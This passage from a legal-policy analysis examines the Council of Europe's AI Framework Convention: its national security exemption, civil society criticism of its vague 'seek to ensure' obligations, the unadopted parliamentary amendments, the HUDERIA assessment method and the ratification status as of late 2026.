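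The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report says the exemption applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so it includes a company working for an intelligence service. But it applies only as far as the activity relates to national security. If an agency also uses the same system for something else, the convention still covers that use. The convention also covers ordinary policing, even against threats to public security, unless national security interests are at stake.

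Neither document defines those interests or names anyone to decide when they are at stake. In practice, the government that wants the exemption will decide first. The phrase "related to" is also looser than the AI Act's term, "exclusively".

The exemption comes "with the understanding that" the activities are consistent with applicable international law, including human rights obligations, and respect the Party's democratic institutions and processes. Hoxtell calls this a victory for civil society, again relying on the civil society representative. The condition is a gain over the AI Act's exemption, which has no similar one. It is less impressive compared with the draft that the Council of Europe published in December 2023, in which every option for this clause already referred to international human rights law.

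Two of those options exempted activities that protected "essential" security interests, but only "if" they complied with international law. A third, the closest to the Conference's second wording, let a Party restrict the treaty's application where necessary to protect such interests, on the same condition. The remaining option allowed measures that a Party itself "determines are necessary", consistent with its international obligations. Civil society groups still objected to an exemption in their open letter of March 2024. The final text dropped "essential" and replaced "if" with "with the understanding that".

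An unlawful surveillance programme would have lost its exemption under the "if" wording, and the Convention's rules on risk assessment and remedies would have applied to it. It is uncertain whether the same is true under "understanding". One could argue that the states agreed to the exemption on the basis that such programmes would be lawful, so an unlawful one loses it. The more natural reading is that the phrase only records an assumption, because the negotiators had a clear condition available and chose different wording. Stoyanova treats the published drafts as preparatory work, which can help to interpret a treaty, so a court could take the change into account. The reasons for the change are unknown because the states' negotiating positions remain confidential.

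The Explanatory Report is firmer, saying that security activities "must nevertheless" comply with applicable international law. Any that interfere with human rights must have a legal basis, respect the essence of the right and, "as applicable" under the relevant treaties, be necessary and proportionate. This is nearly the test the Conference wanted. But the report says it is not an authoritative interpretation, and "as applicable" seems to make the test depend on which treaties already bind the state.

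The wording therefore adds little in law. Each Party keeps its existing human rights obligations and cannot cite the Convention as permission to break them. The requirement to respect democratic institutions might have added more, but the Explanatory Report ties it to each Party's own legislation.

Article 3(3) also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 3(4) excludes national defence entirely, with no "understanding" attached. Its wording is borrowed from the Council of Europe's founding Statute.

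### One face recognition system in two countries

Suppose Norway, a member of the Council of Europe, and Canada, a non-member, both ratify the Convention. In each country, an intelligence service runs face recognition on railway station cameras to look for suspected foreign agents. The system wrongly matches a woman who often attends political protests to one of the suspects, and officers begin to follow her.

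If the purpose is genuinely national security, Article 3(2) exempts both services. The Convention does not require either service to assess the system's error rate, keep records that would help her contest the match, or submit to the oversight body it provides for. If the police used the same cameras to find shoplifters, the Convention would apply to that use in both countries.

In Norway, the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply, so the surveillance would need a clear legal basis and would have to be necessary and proportionate. If the Norwegian courts failed her, she could take her case to the European Court of Human Rights and obtain a binding judgment. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the court held that the authorities had violated a peaceful protester's right to privacy by using face recognition to identify and find him. The court might allow an intelligence service more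 discretion than it allowed the police in that case, but the service would still have to justify what it did.

In Canada, she could rely on the constitution's protection against unreasonable searches and on the UN covenant's ban on "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. The covenant's article on privacy doesn't state the European test of necessity, but the UN Human Rights Committee has read a similar requirement into it. She could complain to that committee after trying the Canadian courts, but its findings do not bind Canada as a Strasbourg judgment binds Norway. In Japan or the United States, she could not complain to the committee, because neither country accepts individual complaints under the covenant.

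A more basic problem in both countries is that she may never learn about the match. The Conference's second wording would not necessarily have solved this, since a government could often justify keeping surveillance secret. In Canada, she would still have had no international court to turn to, because the AI treaty does not create one. But the Canadian service would have had to assess the system's risks or show why skipping the assessment was lawful, necessary and proportionate. An assessment could have revealed the error rate before officers started following people.

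## ECNL's verdict on the final treaty

ECNL published its verdict, *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted*, on 6 June 2024, about three weeks after the Council of Europe adopted the Convention. Writing on behalf of the Conference of INGOs, ECNL declined to join the celebrations, joking that it would rather "seek to ensure" a lame duck tomorrow than celebrate an empty eggshell today. The treaty uses the phrase "seek to ensure", and ECNL thought such wording was one of the treaty's main faults.

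In the statement, ECNL objected to the national security exemption and to "double standards" for the public and private sectors. It also criticised the imprecise language about what states must do, the rewriting of rights as general principles, and the lack of a principle protecting health and the environment. It said the states had "blatantly ignored" calls to avoid these faults.

Francesca Fanucci repeated the complaint about the treaty's language when it opened for signature that September. In SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention*, she called its principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she seriously doubted their legal certainty and enforceability.

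### How vague the obligations are

Some public bodies had made the same criticism before adoption. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of the Parliamentary Assembly, collected their statements in her report on the draft, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions told the final plenary that imprecise language diluted states' commitments. The European Data Protection Supervisor warned that the draft's general and "largely declarative" provisions would lead countries to apply the treaty differently. The Supervisor's office had representatives in the EU's delegation, so the criticism came partly from inside the talks.

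Under Article 15(2), for example, each Party "shall seek to ensure that, as appropriate for the context", people know when they are dealing with an AI system and not a human. If a tax office put a chatbot on its website without telling visitors what it was, the government would have failed in a duty to "ensure" that they knew. Under "seek to ensure", it could reply that it had sent all its agencies guidance on labelling chatbots and that the tax office had overlooked it.

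"As appropriate" is easier to defend than "seek to ensure". According to the Explanatory Report, a notice is unnecessary where the use of AI is obvious, or where telling people about it would defeat its purpose, as in some police work. A chatbot on a government website would probably need a notice. The report gives no similar reason for "seek to ensure".

The phrase makes more sense in Article 5, on protecting democratic institutions. No government can guarantee that nobody will use AI to undermine an election, so it can only promise to try, whereas it does control its own websites. Ævarsdóttir objected to the phrase even in Article 5, because Article 4 requires measures "to ensure" that AI activities are consistent with human rights, which no government can fully guarantee either.

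The drafters made some obligations firm. Under Article 26, each Party "shall ensure" that its oversight bodies act independently and impartially and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. A Party whose regulator had no staff, or no power to obtain documents, would plainly breach this. The commentary still gives Parties some latitude by allowing oversight within a government body that assesses or supervises AI, provided it keeps enough distance from the relevant actors in the executive and the legislature.

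The qualifying phrases are less of a problem than the freedom each Party has to interpret them. The duties to provide affected people with information and procedural safeguards apply only to AI systems that "significantly" affect human rights. The duty to give people enough information to contest a decision applies only if the system made the decision or "substantially informed" it. The Explanatory Report leaves both thresholds to each Party, within the limits of its existing human rights law. If two countries used the same system to detect welfare fraud, one might therefore consider its effects significant enough to tell claimants about it while the other did not. Fanucci's doubts about enforcement are well founded for these thresholds but less convincing for oversight bodies.

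### Rights as principles

Chapter III of the Convention treats equality and privacy as "principles", alongside newer ideas such as reliability and safe innovation. Equality and privacy are already rights under other treaties. The joint civil society letter of 4 July 2023, *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI*, warned that states might treat principles as mere guidelines to interpret under their own law, without the obligations that human rights carry.

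The adopted text does not support the strongest version of this fear. Under Article 6, each Party "shall implement" the principles, and Article 21 protects existing rights. But the chapter gives individuals no new claims. Article 11, for example, obliges a Party to have measures that protect privacy, but a person whose data an AI system had misused would have to rely on older law to claim a right to privacy.

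The drafters did not intend to create new human rights, and they kept the principles general so that states could apply them as circumstances changed. Ævarsdóttir replied that restating privacy and equality as rights would not have created new ones, because the negotiating states were already bound by both rights. She added that the Council of Europe's framework convention on national minorities refers to individual rights, so the "framework" format did not prevent the AI convention from doing the same.

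This answers the drafters' objection, but it also makes the loss look smaller, because if states already owe people these rights, repeating them in another treaty would change little. A right designed for AI would have mattered more. Public drafts from January and December 2023 referred to human review of AI decisions, but Article 15 does not. The Explanatory Report mentions human oversight, including review of a decision, only as an example of what effective safeguards should include.

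### Health and the environment

Those two drafts also had a provision on preserving health and the environment. In the final treaty, the preamble encourages states to consider risks to both, and Article 19 includes environmental implications among the subjects for public consultation. The Explanatory Report adds that risk assessments "can, where appropriate," take account of the need for a healthy environment. Hoxtell credits civil society with this kind of language, but it permits states to consider the environment without requiring them to.

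Article 16 requires measures to assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Suppose a ministry's AI data centre uses so much water for cooling that a nearby town runs short. The shortage could count as a human rights risk if it harmed residents' health or homes. Ævarsdóttir noted that the European Court of Human Rights had recently recognised a right to effective protection from the serious effects of climate change. But if the data centre only dried out a wetland where nobody lived, the Convention would probably not require anyone to assess the damage.

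ECNL's complaint is therefore stronger on the environment than on health, which existing human rights law protects more directly.

### The demands of July 2023

Eleven organisations, including the Conference of INGOs, signed the July 2023 letter, and ECNL endorsed it separately. The letter contains eight demands, several of which can be compared with specific articles of the treaty.

| Demand | Adopted text | Result |
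|---|---|---|
| A definition of AI covering all algorithmic systems used in decisions about people | Article 2 covers systems that infer how to generate outputs | Partly met |
| Coverage of both public bodies and companies | Article 3(1) covers both, but lets Parties choose how to address companies | Partly met |
| No exemption for national security or defence | Article 3(2) and (4) exempt them | Refused |
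| Mandatory impact assessments, with results in a public register | Article 16 requires measures to assess and document risks, but no register | Partly met |
| Clear criteria for bans | Article 16(4) leaves each Party to decide which uses are unacceptable | Refused |
| Effective redress | Article 14 requires remedies and a way to complain, with qualifications | Partly met |
| Independent oversight, both nationally and at the Council of Europe | Article 26 requires it nationally only | Partly met |

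The states met none of these demands in full, but some of the partial results matter much more than others. The definition in Article 2 includes most systems that people would now call AI, but the Explanatory Report distinguishes them from simpler software that follows rules written entirely by humans. A program that refuses housing benefit according to a fixed formula would therefore probably fall outside the treaty, although it could harm people as much as a system that learns from data.

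The treaty comes fairly close to what the letter asked for on redress. It requires that people have "an effective possibility" of complaining to a competent authority. The main limit is that Article 14 requires remedies only as far as a Party's international obligations already do.

Impact assessments are a gain, since Article 16 calls for monitoring and documentation throughout a system's life. But a Party does not have to make every public body assess every system. According to the Explanatory Report, a Party can set risk categories in its regulations, or require detailed assessments only for certain types of system. Publishing the assessments is optional, so journalists and campaigners may never see the results.

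The article on bans is much weaker. A government has to consider a ban only if it finds a use of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### The Parliamentary Assembly's amendments

The Assembly had to give an opinion before ministers could adopt the treaty. In April 2024 it unanimously approved one that welcomed the draft, according to PACE. The opinion also proposed eleven amendments, which Ævarsdóttir had drafted.

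Her proposal on national security would have let a Party restrict the treaty's application only where the AI activities were necessary to protect security or defence and complied with international law. Another would have required measures to preserve health and the environment, and a third would have added the environment to the risk assessments in Article 16. Parties would also have had to create mechanisms for banning or limiting unacceptable uses, protect whistleblowers and give oversight bodies powers to investigate. The remaining amendments concerned elections, judicial review, human review and the role of parliaments.

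ECNL argued that these "constructive amendments" could have significantly improved the treaty. This is true of national security and the environment, but the amendments would not have dealt with all of ECNL's complaints. The Conference of INGOs had asked the Assembly to replace "seek to ensure" with "ensure" in key provisions such as Articles 5(1) and 15(2). Ævarsdóttir agreed that the phrase could cause difficulties, but none of her amendments removed it or turned the principles into rights. She also did not amend the private-sector clause, because she thought it unrealistic to expect the states to reopen that compromise.

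ECNL also wrote that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and the Special Rapporteur on Environmental Defenders had echoed the proposals. The Special Rapporteur works under the Aarhus Convention, a UN treaty on public access to environmental information and justice. ECNL's statement quotes neither official and does not explain which amendments each supported, so it is weak evidence of UN backing for the whole package. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights had asked for several of the same things in March, including clear criteria for bans and a right to human review.

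None of the eleven amendments appears in the treaty that ministers adopted on 17 May. The Explanatory Report mentions human review and whistleblowers, but so did the draft that the Assembly examined. It even repeats that draft's mistake of referring to the oversight bodies in Article 25, although they are in Article 26.

The timetable left little room for changes. The committee had finished its work in mid-March, and any major amendment would have meant going back to governments that had only just reached a compromise. "Ignored" is a fair word for what happened to the amendments, but less so for the negotiations as a whole, which gave civil society part of what it wanted on assessments, complaints and oversight.

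### The case for a flexible treaty

The Assembly welcomed the treaty despite its many faults because it valued the treaty's potential reach. Ævarsdóttir accepted that states with different legal traditions needed some discretion to join. She expected later agreements to add detail for particular sectors, such as policing and health care, and hoped that regular reporting and peer pressure would lead Parties to do more over time.

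Hoxtell adds that general principles may last longer than rules written for today's technology. They also give countries with little experience of regulating AI a starting point that requires few resources, and national judges could use them when applying existing rights to AI. He accepts that their flexibility will lead to uneven implementation.

Supporters often cite the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which had 76 Parties by early 2025, but it is an imperfect precedent. It requires states to criminalise specific acts, such as illegal access to computer systems, so a treaty can be fairly precise and still attract many countries. However, it also lets states opt out of certain provisions through reservations. The AI Convention allows only one reservation, for federal states, so nearly all its flexibility had to be written into the text.

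Campaigners had argued in a letter to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken that if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States should seek an exception for itself instead of asking every other country to give up safeguards. This would have kept stronger obligations for states willing to accept them. But a treaty with many individual exceptions can be as uneven as one with loose wording, though the differences would at least be visible.

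The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) signed the July 2023 letter but viewed the final treaty much more favourably than ECNL did. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) presents the treaty as a framework for protecting rights while promoting responsible innovation. CAIDP's founder, Marc Rotenberg, had taken part in the negotiations. His *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) emphasises the treaty's provisions on remedies, transparency and oversight, and lists endorsements from the International Bar Association and the AI researchers Virginia Dignum and Stuart Russell.

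Rotenberg's summary is generous in places. He writes that the Convention recognises the need to prohibit certain AI systems, but Article 16(4) only requires each Party to consider bans on uses it already finds unacceptable. He also says that the treaty's progress will depend on ratification, implementation and enforcement, and ECNL would probably agree. The two organisations seem to differ mainly in how much they expect states to do under a treaty that places so few obligations on them.

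### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe has tried to make the duty to assess risks more concrete with HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It developed the method with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and published it in November 2024. Users identify and document a system's risks and plan how to reduce them. Any country can use HUDERIA, even if it hasn't signed the Convention.

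Hoxtell reports that members and observers have tested HUDERIA and that a training event in June 2025 involved 100 participants from 30 countries. He thinks the method could make implementation more consistent. That would address part of ECNL's complaint about vagueness, but only in practice, because HUDERIA is voluntary. Governments can adapt it to their own circumstances or ignore it without breaching the treaty.

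ECNL mentioned the planned method in *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024), a short article for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network to which it belongs. In the article, ECNL promised to monitor what the Council and the states did next and to press for more cooperation with civil society. ECNL has no known assessment of HUDERIA itself, and its last known public comment on the treaty is Fanucci's from September 2024.

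### Ratification

The EU ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). By 23 October, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories but no other ratification. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

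Some websites have announced the treaty's entry into force too early. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) gave the date as 1 November 2025 and listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified the treaty, but none of the three had. Reports that it entered into force in March 2026 are also wrong, because nobody had ratified it by then.

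The signatures partly support the argument for flexibility. Fifteen of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU have signed, but only five of the 11 non-member states that took part in the negotiations have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under the Trump administration, although American objections did much to loosen the text. He still expects the treaty to gain enough ratifications to enter into force.

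Under Article 30, the Convention cannot enter into force until at least three months after its fifth ratification. It had only one by 23 October 2026, so the earliest possible date is 1 February 2027. Its first Parties will then have two years to submit their initial reports, so the first official accounts of how governments interpret "seek to ensure" may not appear until 2029.
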